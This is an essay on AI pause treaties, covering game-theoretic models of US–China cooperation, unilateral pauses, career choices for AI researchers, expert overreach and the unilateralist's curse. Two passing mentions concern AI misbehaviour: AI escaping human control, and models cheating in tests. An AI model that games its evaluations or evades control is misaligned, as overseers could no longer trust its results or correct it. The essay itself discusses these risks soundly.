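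Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If one country catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the open race resumes. With a 32% chance of being caught, cheating brings an average of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, no better than complying.

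As the time to respond shrinks, keeping that 32% chance takes more intensive monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't spend more than that on inspections. Under Gan's cost assumptions, monitoring costs more than that once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
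|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and each can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable. Gan illustrates this with a reduction in the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. The agreement still holds at month 31.8. After that, Gan's proposed 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

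The result gives negotiators a reason to limit chip production as well as training, a step that the 2025 draft treaty leaves to its council. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute grows, so a cap that both countries kept would keep it from shrinking.

Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and some of the results are fragile. A 32% chance of failure is enough to deter a government that compares average outcomes, but a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The main example also uses much lower risks than the rest of the model, in which an open race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. With a risk that high, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but cooperation can then hold only from month 6.1 to month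 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, each country has less to gain from cooperating and the agreement lasts only a few days. Halving the monitoring cost extends that to 5.3 months.

The risk of catastrophe also depends heavily on what happens after the first country finishes. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7% if the winner can somehow make the other country's programme safe, but the risk is 79% if that programme carries on with its weaker safety research. Growing compute shortens an agreement's life, and cheaper monitoring extends it. For a government choosing between treaties, the direction of these effects is more useful than the exact number of months.

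### Whether the United States should pause first

Some supporters of an international pause oppose a US pause that comes before any agreement with China. They argue that a country needs its lead most when AI becomes dangerous, because the lead determines how long it can then stop to fix problems without falling behind. They think a pause now would use up the US lead and leave the two countries about level at that point. They compare it to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons in the hope that Russia and China would follow. They also want campaigners to consider what happens if there is never a treaty. A unilateral pause that makes a treaty slightly more likely could still be a mistake if it makes a world without one much more dangerous.

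Supporters of a unilateral pause reply that the lead may not shrink by as much as critics fear:

- China might slow down too, since it would have less to fear from an American breakthrough.
- Chinese companies that copy American models would have nothing new to copy.
- If China did pull ahead, it might have a comfortable lead of its own and so more time to be careful.

The critics accept that these things could happen but expect the gap to close on balance. They also point out that a pause now would slow the follower mostly early on, when delay is less useful.

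Gan's simple equations partly support both sides. If the leader stops for six months, it loses about two-thirds of its lead in capability, even though the follower slows down. But if the leader then returns to its old speed, the follower can't keep up at first, and the gap widens again, to about 86% of the original lead after a year. A leader that pauses well before the dangerous stage would therefore have more of its lead left at that stage than one that pauses just before it. If that stage is only a few months away, the leader would have little time to recover its lead.

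The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland writes that the pause is meant to buy time and "signal seriousness to China". If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

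The fallback makes a trial pause much less of a gamble than an unconditional pause. In the worked case, suppose the risk is 30% and the United States thinks there is a 40% chance that China would respond by pausing. That is below the 54% threshold, so a permanent pause would be a mistake. But a trial pause is better than racing if the United States can see what China does and resume in time, and if the loss from the delay is less than 2 on the scale where a safe win is worth 10. A loss of 2 corresponds to the American chance of winning a race falling from 50% to about 21%. The dispute is largely about how much a failed trial would reduce that chance, and whether a government that had paused would resume.

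Amodei rejects even a trial pause. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, he argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that China would neglect safety if it led, and that even if it avoided disaster, it could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. His plan therefore combines safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls".

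Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei's argument has gaps. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots, factories and drones, so it is unclear what a lead in AI means or how a small lead would bring military control. Amodei also warns that AI may escape human control, yet assumes that a Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. An overwhelming American lead could also cause a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

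Amodei's preferred measures do badly in Gan's model. The table compares ways in which the leader could restrain itself while the follower races.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe in either country |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |
| Makes researchers use models from some months earlier | 87% |
| Limits capabilities research to 5% of compute throughout and gives safety research 25% | 41% |
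| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |

The third option is similar to the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. It backfires because most of its delay comes late, when models are most dangerous, which lets the reckless follower catch up. A steady limit on research compute spreads the delay out. This supports the AI Futures Project's preference for compute caps, but it is not independent support, because Gan took several assumptions from that group. The figures also assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, every option in the table leaves a risk of at least 86%.

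Amodei would slow down by as much as the American lead allows, and Lifland would do nearly the same if talks failed. They disagree about whether to stop first to test China's willingness to do the same, and about how much time safety requires. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, whereas Lifland wants more than any plausible American lead could provide.

### How the assumptions compare with late 2026

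Gan's six-month lag comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimated a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. Amodei's figure of six to twelve months is similar. These are informed guesses about the best models. Nobody has measured the catch-up time, because the leader has never stopped.

Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which it regards as the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage over China at about ten to one and estimates that the specific measures most safety advocates want would reduce it by only 1% or 2%. It adds that most people who want a complete pause want a mutual one.

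The follower in Gan's model does its own research as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute, so it is much weaker than a country at a ten-to-one disadvantage. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so a country with a tenth of the leader's compute would work at about 32% of the leader's speed, rather than the 13% Gan uses. Gan also tested followers at 27% and 42% of the leader's speed. Cooperation held until month 8.0 at 27% and month 2.5 at 42%. If China uses its chips as efficiently as the United States, an agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost would probably last well under a year. Cheaper inspections would be more valuable than the main example suggests.

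Chinese companies can also catch up by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

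The official's view would support Gan's high figure for diffusion, in which case a US pause would slow China considerably and better security would lengthen the lead. In Gan's model, halving diffusion gives the leader 2.9 more months before the follower catches up, while halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity, a stand-in for chip controls, gives it 1.3. If the other two sources are right, China can do more by itself and a unilateral pause is riskier. American officials who blame distillation for China's progress are therefore making a unilateral pause look safer, perhaps unintentionally.

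**What China's leaders want.** In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) interpreted Xi Jinping's April 2025 remarks to the Politburo as showing that the party knows where it is behind and is mobilising to catch up with and surpass the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited 2025 research that found no good evidence that China is racing to AGI. Both could be right, since a country can want to lead in AI without hurrying towards superintelligence.

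A more recent sign of concern is *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In the worked case, a leadership that believed the essay might well put the risk above 20%. But a theory journal doesn't decide policy, and a government could publish such a warning to encourage its rival to slow down.

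President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press. By early November he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported, and later that month he told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". These statements would give a Chinese official little reason to be 54% sure that the United States would keep to a pause. An assurance game requires trust on both sides, though much of the American debate is about whether anyone can trust China.

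The White House took steps towards an incident hotline during a Chinese state visit in September 2026, and Amodei welcomed them in a footnote. A hotline could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and regular use might give each side some confidence in the other. It would not reveal a secret breakout, because a government breaking the pause would not report itself.

It might still help governments react faster, which matters a great deal in Gan's model. If the leader takes one month to restart after discovering a breakout, the agreement lasts 14.8 months instead of 18.9. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI's progress. A month may therefore be optimistic for a decision that would restart an arms race.

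The evidence fits an assurance game at least as well as a prisoner's dilemma, since people close to both governments have said that AI could be catastrophic. But this evidence does not show that either government trusts the other enough to pause.

### What a single researcher can learn from the models

The players in both games are states. A researcher who resigns doesn't noticeably change the risk of catastrophe or either government's confidence in the other, so the 54% threshold doesn't help a researcher decide whether to take a job. Grace complains that people discuss what "we" should do without saying who they mean, and often plan on behalf of the United States when they could be asking what they themselves can do.

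Gan's account of diffusion is more useful because it describes what happens to a leading country's research. Capabilities research meant to keep democracies ahead of China also gives China more to copy. In the constant-speed version of the model, making the whole American frontier 1% faster eventually lengthens a six-month lead by only about half a day, and both countries reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

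In the earlier illustration, losing one of 3,000 researchers slowed progress by one part in 37,500, which would shorten the United States' lead over China by about two minutes. An ordinary researcher who stays only to preserve that lead is therefore achieving very little, and has little reason to fear that resigning would let China win.

In the model, using security work to reduce diffusion by 1% lengthens the lead by nearly two days, about four times as much as a 1% increase in speed. Unlike an increase in speed, it doesn't bring danger closer. The model doesn't show how hard either improvement would be to achieve, so this result is only a reason to look into security jobs.

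Grace's spreadsheet model is the most relevant one for someone choosing between safety and capabilities research. In it, one side puts all its effort into capabilities. The other can do the same and have an even chance of winning, or put everything into safety and be certain to lose. Half of that safety work also protects the winner. Grace set the chance of doom from AI that doesn't share human goals at only 7% and assumed that the opponent would make somewhat worse use of a victory. Even so, the second side did best by working entirely on safety, because making its opponent's AI safer was worth more than winning with an unsafe one.

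The result depends on how much safety work reaches the other side. In this model, a researcher whose findings stay inside one company does less good than one who publishes them, so someone comparing two safety jobs should ask what each employer allows people to publish.

Gan's results also support working on inspection technology. Halving the cost of monitoring extended the example agreement by at least 13 months, about twice as much as matched safety research did. No single engineer would halve that cost, and the work would help only if governments signed an agreement. But relatively few people work on it, and its value does not depend on persuading anyone else to resign.

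## When confidence about one question carries over to the other

Someone who becomes sure that a friend should leave capabilities research has some reason to think governments should agree on a pause, because the two conclusions share some premises. But each also depends on claims that have little to do with the other, so that person may feel surer about a pause than is justified.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

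The usual argument to a capabilities researcher at an American frontier company goes like this:

1. Unless something slows them down, companies will soon build AI that could cause a catastrophe. (Shared)
2. A delay would do more good than harm. (Shared)
3. The researcher's work speeds the company up, and nobody else would supply all of it. (Career only)
4. Rivals would not use the company's lost time in a way that cancelled the benefit. (Career only)
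5. The researcher would not do more good by staying. (Career only)

Therefore, the researcher should not do this work.

The argument for an international pause starts in the same place:

1. Unless something slows them down, companies will soon build AI that could cause a catastrophe. (Shared)
2. A delay would do more good than harm. (Shared)
3. The governments that matter might sign an agreement. (Policy only)
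4. They might also keep it, or catch a breakout early enough to respond. (Policy only)
5. The pause would end at a sensible time and would not cause some other disaster, such as leaving a few people in control of AI. (Policy only)
6. The chance of success is worth the risk that the talks fail or the agreement collapses. (Policy only)

Therefore, governments should try to agree on a pause.

Even the premise about delay differs slightly between the two arguments. One resignation delays one company by minutes or days, whereas a treaty might delay everybody for decades. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. Someone who believed that could welcome the small delay from a resignation and still think a 20-year pause was a terrible idea.

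The argument that a researcher should leave to avoid complicity does not depend on any premise about delay, so the only premise it shares with the argument for a pause is the one about danger.

Some invented probabilities show how much confidence should carry over. Suppose an adviser is 80% sure that both shared premises are true. If those premises are true, the adviser thinks the remaining premises of the career argument have a 90% chance of being true, and those of the policy argument a 30% chance. The whole career argument then has a 72% chance of being sound, and the policy argument 24%. If an accident makes the adviser 95% sure of the shared premises, the figures rise to about 86% and 29%. The accident is evidence for both conclusions, but most of the doubt about the treaty comes from the policy argument's remaining premises rather than from doubt about the danger.

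The accident might also frighten governments into cooperating. If that raised the probability of the remaining policy premises from 30% to 50%, the policy argument's overall probability would be about 48%. An adviser who thinks the accident has made governments more willing to cooperate needs evidence about governments, because the accident shows only that AI is dangerous.

Doubt about one question carries over to the other more easily than confidence does. An adviser who decides that delay does more harm than good has to give up both numbered arguments. The adviser could still tell people to leave, but only for some other reason, such as complicity.

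### How rivals can reverse the policy answer

Suppose a pause that all its members keep is worth +10 compared with never attempting one. A pause that somebody breaks is worth −6, because the honest members lose time while the cheat gains on them. A failed attempt to negotiate a pause is worth −0.5, because it wastes effort and political support. The table gives three sets of beliefs about how the attempt would turn out.

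| Outcome | Value | Partners who keep half their agreements | Partners who keep a fifth | Partners who seldom sign but usually comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments sign and keep the pause | +10 | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Governments sign and somebody breaks it | −6 | 25% | 40% | 5% |
| The talks fail | −0.5 | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Average result | | +0.75 | −1.65 | +0.275 |

If partners keep half of the agreements they sign, the average is 2.5 − 1.5 − 0.25 = +0.75, so the attempt is worthwhile. If they keep only a fifth, the average is 1 − 2.4 − 0.25 = −1.65, and the same proposal is a mistake. The two cases differ only in how reliable the partners are, since the danger from AI and the chance of a signature are the same in both. If governments sign half the time, the attempt is worthwhile only when a signed agreement has at least a 41% chance of holding.

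A low chance of success doesn't by itself rule out the proposal. If partners seldom sign but usually comply, the pause has only a 10% chance of success, the same as if they usually cheat. But the average outcome is positive in the first case, because most failures happen during negotiations, where they do little harm. If there were no danger of a broken agreement, a 5% chance of success would be enough. "China will never agree" is therefore a weaker objection than "China will agree and then cheat".

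Inspections can change the answer even if partners cheat just as often. Suppose partners still break four in five agreements, but inspectors catch them early enough that a broken pause is worth −1 instead of −6. The average then rises from −1.65 to +0.35.

Extreme fear of AI has a similar effect. To someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost certain without a pause, a broken agreement can't make the future much worse. If they value it at −0.5, the same as failed talks, then an attempt with a 10% chance of success has an average value of +0.55, however the other 90% is split between failed talks and a broken agreement. People who are nearly certain of disaster can therefore be confident about whether to attempt a treaty while knowing very little about diplomacy. They would still need that knowledge to choose between treaties.

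All these values are invented, and the −6 matters most. Someone who sets it at −2 instead should support the attempt with the partners who keep half their agreements, and would find it almost exactly break-even with those who keep only a fifth.

### Whether career advice needs geopolitics

If a researcher's only reason for leaving an American AI company is to slow it down, then what the company's rivals are like, including those in China, matters to the decision, even though no foreign government will respond to one resignation.

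Suppose that slowing the company by a year would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if its rivals slowed down too, but raise it by one point if a reckless rival took the lead. If the effect is proportional to the delay, the 42-minute delay from the illustrative resignation would change the risk only very slightly, but it would still raise the risk if a reckless rival took the lead. A researcher who thinks there is a 60% chance that rivals would slow down and a 40% chance that a reckless one would take the lead should expect only a fifth of the benefit that the delay would bring if rivals slowed down.

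The physicist Joseph Rotblat made two decisions that depended on how he judged the threat from a rival, Germany. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* how he realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When the war broke out, he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

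However, a researcher deciding whether to leave an American AI company in order to slow it needs different facts about rivals than someone judging whether a treaty would work. If China refused every treaty but copied so much from American companies that slowing one of them also slowed China, leaving would help slightly, but a campaign for a treaty would fail. If China would keep a treaty faithfully but race recklessly without one, the treaty would be well worth having, but slowing a single American company would slightly increase the danger. Advice to leave in order to slow an American company is closer to advice on a unilateral American slowdown than to advice on an international pause.

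Other reasons for leaving depend much less on geopolitics. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said that OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety. A researcher who believes this could decide that working there is wrong without knowing what the competitors would do. Someone who leaves because they can do more good in another job usually doesn't need to know that either. The exception is a job whose value depends on foreign governments, such as designing inspection equipment for a treaty.

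One version of the moral argument tells each person to act as they would want everyone in the race to act, which makes rivals' behaviour relevant again. Carlsmith considers this reasoning for a whole company. Some theories of decision-making say that if other developers reason as the company does, it should choose as though it were choosing for all of them, which would favour stopping. But he thinks that some developers, and some who may join the race later, would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices do not depend on the company's, so the argument for stopping alone is much weaker. Their behaviour is irrelevant if the rule is simply never to help build such a system.

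Some campaigners apply that simpler rule to countries, arguing that every government should stop dangerous AI development whether or not the others do. For anyone who accepts the rule for both people and countries, confidence about resigning carries over to a unilateral pause. But someone could accept it for people and reject it for countries, because a researcher who resigns on principle mainly risks their own career, while a government acts on behalf of millions of people whom a rival could harm. And even if every country should stop, it does not follow that any of them would keep an agreement to do so.

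### From a global stop to one resignation

People also reason in the opposite direction. They become convinced that the whole world should stop and conclude that nobody who agrees should work at an AI company.

Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic is a good test because he addressed both questions in one post. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology will destroy humanity's whole future. He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid Anthropic and its rivals from building superintelligence until people understood much better how to do it safely. But he denies that this means Anthropic should shut down alone in the actual world, or "still less, that no one concerned about AI safety should work there".

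One reader called the post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that Carlsmith was straining to justify taking the job. Another reader answered that Carlsmith disagreed with his critics about how strong the objections were. Carlsmith is consistent about the pace of AI. A global stop would bind every company, which would prevent others from replacing the people who stopped work and rivals from pulling ahead. His refusing a job would do neither. The first reader has a stronger case about complicity, because a double-digit chance of disaster makes helping to build the technology harder to excuse, even if the individual's work is useful.

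Carlsmith defends doing good work at a harmful company, but he admits in a footnote that it's a further question whether such a job is morally permissible even when its results are good. He doesn't fully answer that question, and he relies partly on a strong intuition about people he knows. Readers who don't share the intuition have less reason to accept his conclusion.

The same critic objected, more practically, that Carlsmith could instead work for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. This is a better argument for refusing the job than Carlsmith's support for restraint alone, because it compares two things he could actually do. Carlsmith says that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere.

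Carlsmith argues that AI companies can promote restraint by setting an example in testing for danger, sharing evidence of it and supporting suitable laws. He is replying to some advocates of restraint who think it is always better to work for it from outside, since the companies have strong reasons to resist. He admits he is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic taking such steps at a crippling cost to its business, so his reply is strongest for steps that would cost the company less.

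It is easy to be more confident that a global stop would be good than that quitting would help. But people who say a global stop would be good usually mean one that everybody keeps to. It is harder to show that governments should try to bring one about, as the table of outcomes showed. Karnofsky distinguished these two claims in *We're Not Ready*. He put the risk of a world run by AI with harmful goals somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI fairly soon, and he would have chosen for the whole world to pause. But he had no settled view on whether he should prioritise campaigning for any particular policy. He did think at least somebody should campaign for a pause, partly to show how far the public could be mobilised.

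A researcher could consistently be 90% sure that the world would be better off stopping, 50% sure that governments should attempt it now, and 30% sure that quitting would do any good. If the researcher later learned that a treaty was certain to fail, the 50% should fall sharply, but the 90% need not change.

### What AI researchers and diplomats each know

Researchers who sign open letters or testify to politicians often speak about treaties as well as AI. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) examines experts who confidently judge questions in fields where they lack competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

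Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls a question hybridized if answering it requires evidence or skills from more than one field. Whether governments should agree to pause AI is a hybridized question, since answering it requires knowledge of both computing and international politics.

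AI researchers know much that negotiators need to know. They can estimate how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model and how quickly better methods will make a compute limit too loose, and they can judge whether a company could get round the limit by using more reinforcement learning. They may also know what current models can do before the public does. But they can't infer from any of this whether Chinese officials would accept foreign inspectors, which American promises those officials would believe, or how many allies would keep up sanctions for ten years.

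Diplomats who worked on earlier arms treaties have the opposite problem. They may have seen governments stall inspections or exploit vague wording, but they could easily write a bad treaty if they think of a model as being like a missile. For example, they might rely on inspectors to confirm that a government had destroyed a model, or leave a limit on compute unchanged for ten years.

Neither group has special authority over how much risk people should accept in return for better medicine or more wealth. An engineer can estimate the risk and a diplomat can say what other governments would tolerate, but the public has a claim to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk.

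Technical evidence alone can justify a confident opinion about treaties only for a researcher so sure of disaster that almost any attempt at a treaty would be worthwhile. A researcher could also try to defend such an opinion by saying that international politics offers no evidence worth considering, but that is hard to believe about a proposal that depends on what governments do.

A third defence is that clear thinking works in any field. Ballantyne reports an experiment by the psychologist Samuel Wineburg, who asked historians and high school students to explain events at the Battle of Lexington, the start of the American Revolution, from inconsistent documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods did better than the students. Skills can transfer between neighbouring subjects, although they help less as the subjects become more different.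 A researcher who has spent years trying to stop models from cheating in tests may be quite good at spotting loopholes in an inspection scheme, but that experience is much less likely to help in predicting a vote in the US Senate.

People can also apply a familiar skill where it doesn't belong. In another study that Ballantyne cites, experimenters told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. About three-quarters gave a number, though the question gave no information about it. Someone who is good at mathematics could make a similar mistake when estimating the probability that China will cheat.

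Ballantyne's standard may be too strict for fields that overlap. If a chip engineer says a treaty clause will not work, the negotiator should listen, even if the engineer doesn't know how to negotiate a better one. Finding a mistake generally takes less expertise than designing the whole agreement. It would also be a pity if researchers said nothing about treaties, because they have some evidence that nobody else has.

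Ballantyne suggests three legitimate ways for experts to take part. They can learn the other field, work with people who know it, or limit themselves to claims of the form "if the other field shows this, that follows". For example, a researcher could say that if inspectors can find every cluster of more than 1,000 chips, a cheat would need a certain number of months to train a banned model. A diplomat or an intelligence officer would then have to judge whether inspectors could find them all.

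Pachocki's forecast is a borderline case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the day before Coxon resigned, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the world was not ready for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily. He is an expert on how quickly models are improving and presumably knows what OpenAI intends. But whether its rivals would slow down depends on their managers, their investors and eventually their governments, and he has less evidence about them.

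### When a disclaimer is enough

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) discusses the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts who speak outside their field should make clear they are not giving expert testimony when people might think they are. Satta thinks this guideline is inadequate in court and that expert witnesses should not make claims outside their field there at all.

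The case of Curtis Weeks shows why. Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face in 1988, and a jury convicted him of attempted murder. The charge required an act that could have killed the guard, and saliva does not transmit HIV. The prosecution's "experts on HIV" included a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, who both testified that Weeks could have infected the guard. The defence called a doctor who ran research on HIV and knew of no one infected that way. An appeals court upheld the conviction, saying that the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who thought saliva could transmit the virus.

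A blog post about a treaty doesn't need Satta's rule, because readers can look for other opinions and nobody will go to prison because of the post. A legislative hearing is harder to classify. Politicians can call diplomats as well as AI researchers, but they may not, and a famous researcher's guess about China could influence a vote as much as their knowledge of chips. A researcher in that position would do better to decline the question about China and name someone who could answer it, since a disclaimer at the start of an hour's testimony is easy to forget.

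### The unilateralist's curse

Experts can misjudge an action even within their own field, and this is more dangerous when any one of them can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each do something that affects everybody, and each decides by their own estimate of whether it would be good, the most optimistic person will do it. Even if they all mean well, that person has probably overestimated its value the most.

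In the simplest version of their model, each of N people estimates the true value of an action with a random error. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1, meaning that about two-thirds of estimates are within 1 of the truth, and the true value of the action is −1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of judging the action good, so the chance that this harmful action goes ahead is about 16% with one person and about 50% with four.

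If four companies could each build a dangerous model, caution at three of them would not be enough, which is an argument for a rule that binds all four. The same argument applies to governments, because national laws only move the decision from companies to countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the nation with the most favourable view of an action will be the most likely to allow it.

Agreements that require everyone's consent have the reverse problem, because one pessimist can block something good. Suppose a treaty's true value is +1 and every country makes errors of the same size. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses to sign is 29% with two countries and 58% with five. The 2025 draft treaty also gives the United States and China a veto over ending the pause, so on the same assumptions there would be a 29% chance that at least one of them wrongly objected to resuming once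 it was safe.

Real companies and governments don't fit the model exactly. They have selfish reasons for what they do, and they read the same research, so their errors are not independent. If every company makes the same mistake, consulting the others will not reveal it.

Leaking a model's weights is like these cases, since any of hundreds of employees might be able to do it and nobody could undo it. The curse is therefore a good reason for an employee to hesitate before releasing something dangerous that colleagues have all kept secret. It is not a reason to stay in a job, because one researcher's resignation does not impose much on anybody else.

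Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies, which suit different situations:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anybody acts.
- Each person can demand a better result from their own estimate, on the assumption that they are the most optimistic. In one example with four people, nobody should act unless their estimate exceeds 1, instead of 0.
- People can leave the decision to a law, a vote or some other common procedure, even if they still disagree with the result.

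The microbiologists behind the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research waited to resume the work until attendees at a February 1975 conference agreed on guidelines for it.

The main objection is that many people who defied the majority turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought nobody should leak them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues admit history doesn't clearly support a rule of conformity. They answer that successful rebels may be more memorable. They add that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm, because other pressures may have kept people from doing it often enough.

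Those pressures differ between building AI and warning people about it. A company that builds a more powerful model may earn billions, so little offsets the curse. An employee who speaks out may lose shares, friends and influence, so people probably speak out too rarely. The curse is therefore a stronger argument for restraining developers than for silencing critics. Asking researchers not to discuss treaties would also be odd, because sharing evidence is one of the remedies for the curse.

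Readers should still consider that researchers who publish advice may be more confident than those who don't. If 1,000 researchers consider publishing advice on a treaty and only the 20 most confident do, the whole group will look surer than it is. Surveys that include those who didn't publish are a better guide to what researchers believe.

### How to word the advice

An adviser can prevent much of the confusion between the two questions by saying who the advice is for, what it assumes about other people and what fact would change it. The table gives an example of each kind.

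| | Advice to a researcher | Advice to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | "You do capabilities research at an American frontier company and have an offer of safety work elsewhere." | "This is for the governments of the United States and China." |
| The advice | "Take the offer, because you would do more good there." | "Negotiate a joint pause on training above a fixed amount of compute." |
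| What it assumes about others | "Your company will replace you, and nobody else will leave because you did." | "Each of you would sign if the other did, and each can detect a breakout within three months." |
| What would change it | "Stay if almost nobody else could do the safety work you have begun on the side." | "Do not sign if a secret project could overtake you before inspectors found it." |

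The researcher's column doesn't mention any foreign government because the reason given is better work elsewhere. If the reason were to slow the American company, the adviser would have to add an assumption about rivals, such as "Chinese companies will lose about as much time as yours does".

Published advice reaches people it doesn't fit. Forlini describes how Coxon's appeal to lab researchers turned up in her group chat, where a friend who reports on the arts asked what to do about the coming AI apocalypse. Other people on social media began telling the public to call their legislators. Coxon could have added a sentence for readers who don't work in AI, even if only to say that he had no advice for them yet.

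What the advice assumes about others needs to be specific enough for somebody to check. "If everyone cooperates" is too vague, since almost any plan works if everyone cooperates. An adviser should also say how likely the assumption is, or admit to not knowing. Otherwise, readers may remember the recommendation and forget that it depends on the assumption.

Naming a fact that would change the advice shows which kind of expert could correct the adviser. An engineer may know how long a secret project would take, but the adviser should ask someone who has negotiated inspections whether a government would tolerate them. An adviser who can't think of any such fact is probably relying on a moral rule and ought to say so.

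It also helps to state what the advice leaves open. Karnofsky worried that people would think he opposed policies he supported because he didn't campaign for them. People can also infer support that isn't there. The employees who signed the July statement asked for tools to pace AI, and the Inquirer then cited Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI as echoing their concerns. Signatories who didn't want a ban could have said so in a sentence.

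Many campaigners would reject this style for slogans. They argue that "pause AI" is easy to remember, and that admitting a treaty is unlikely makes it less likely. That is a fair point about placards, but not about briefings for ministers, who have to choose the terms and deal with the consequences if another country cheats. Campaigners can keep the slogan short and publish their assumptions separately, as long as the two don't contradict each other, since putting "Pause now" on a document that recommends waiting for China would mislead people.

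Advisers who answer both questions should state their confidence in each answer separately. For example, an adviser could say, "I am 80% sure you should take the other job and 40% sure governments should try for a treaty this year." This is clumsy, but it makes the two judgements hard to confuse.
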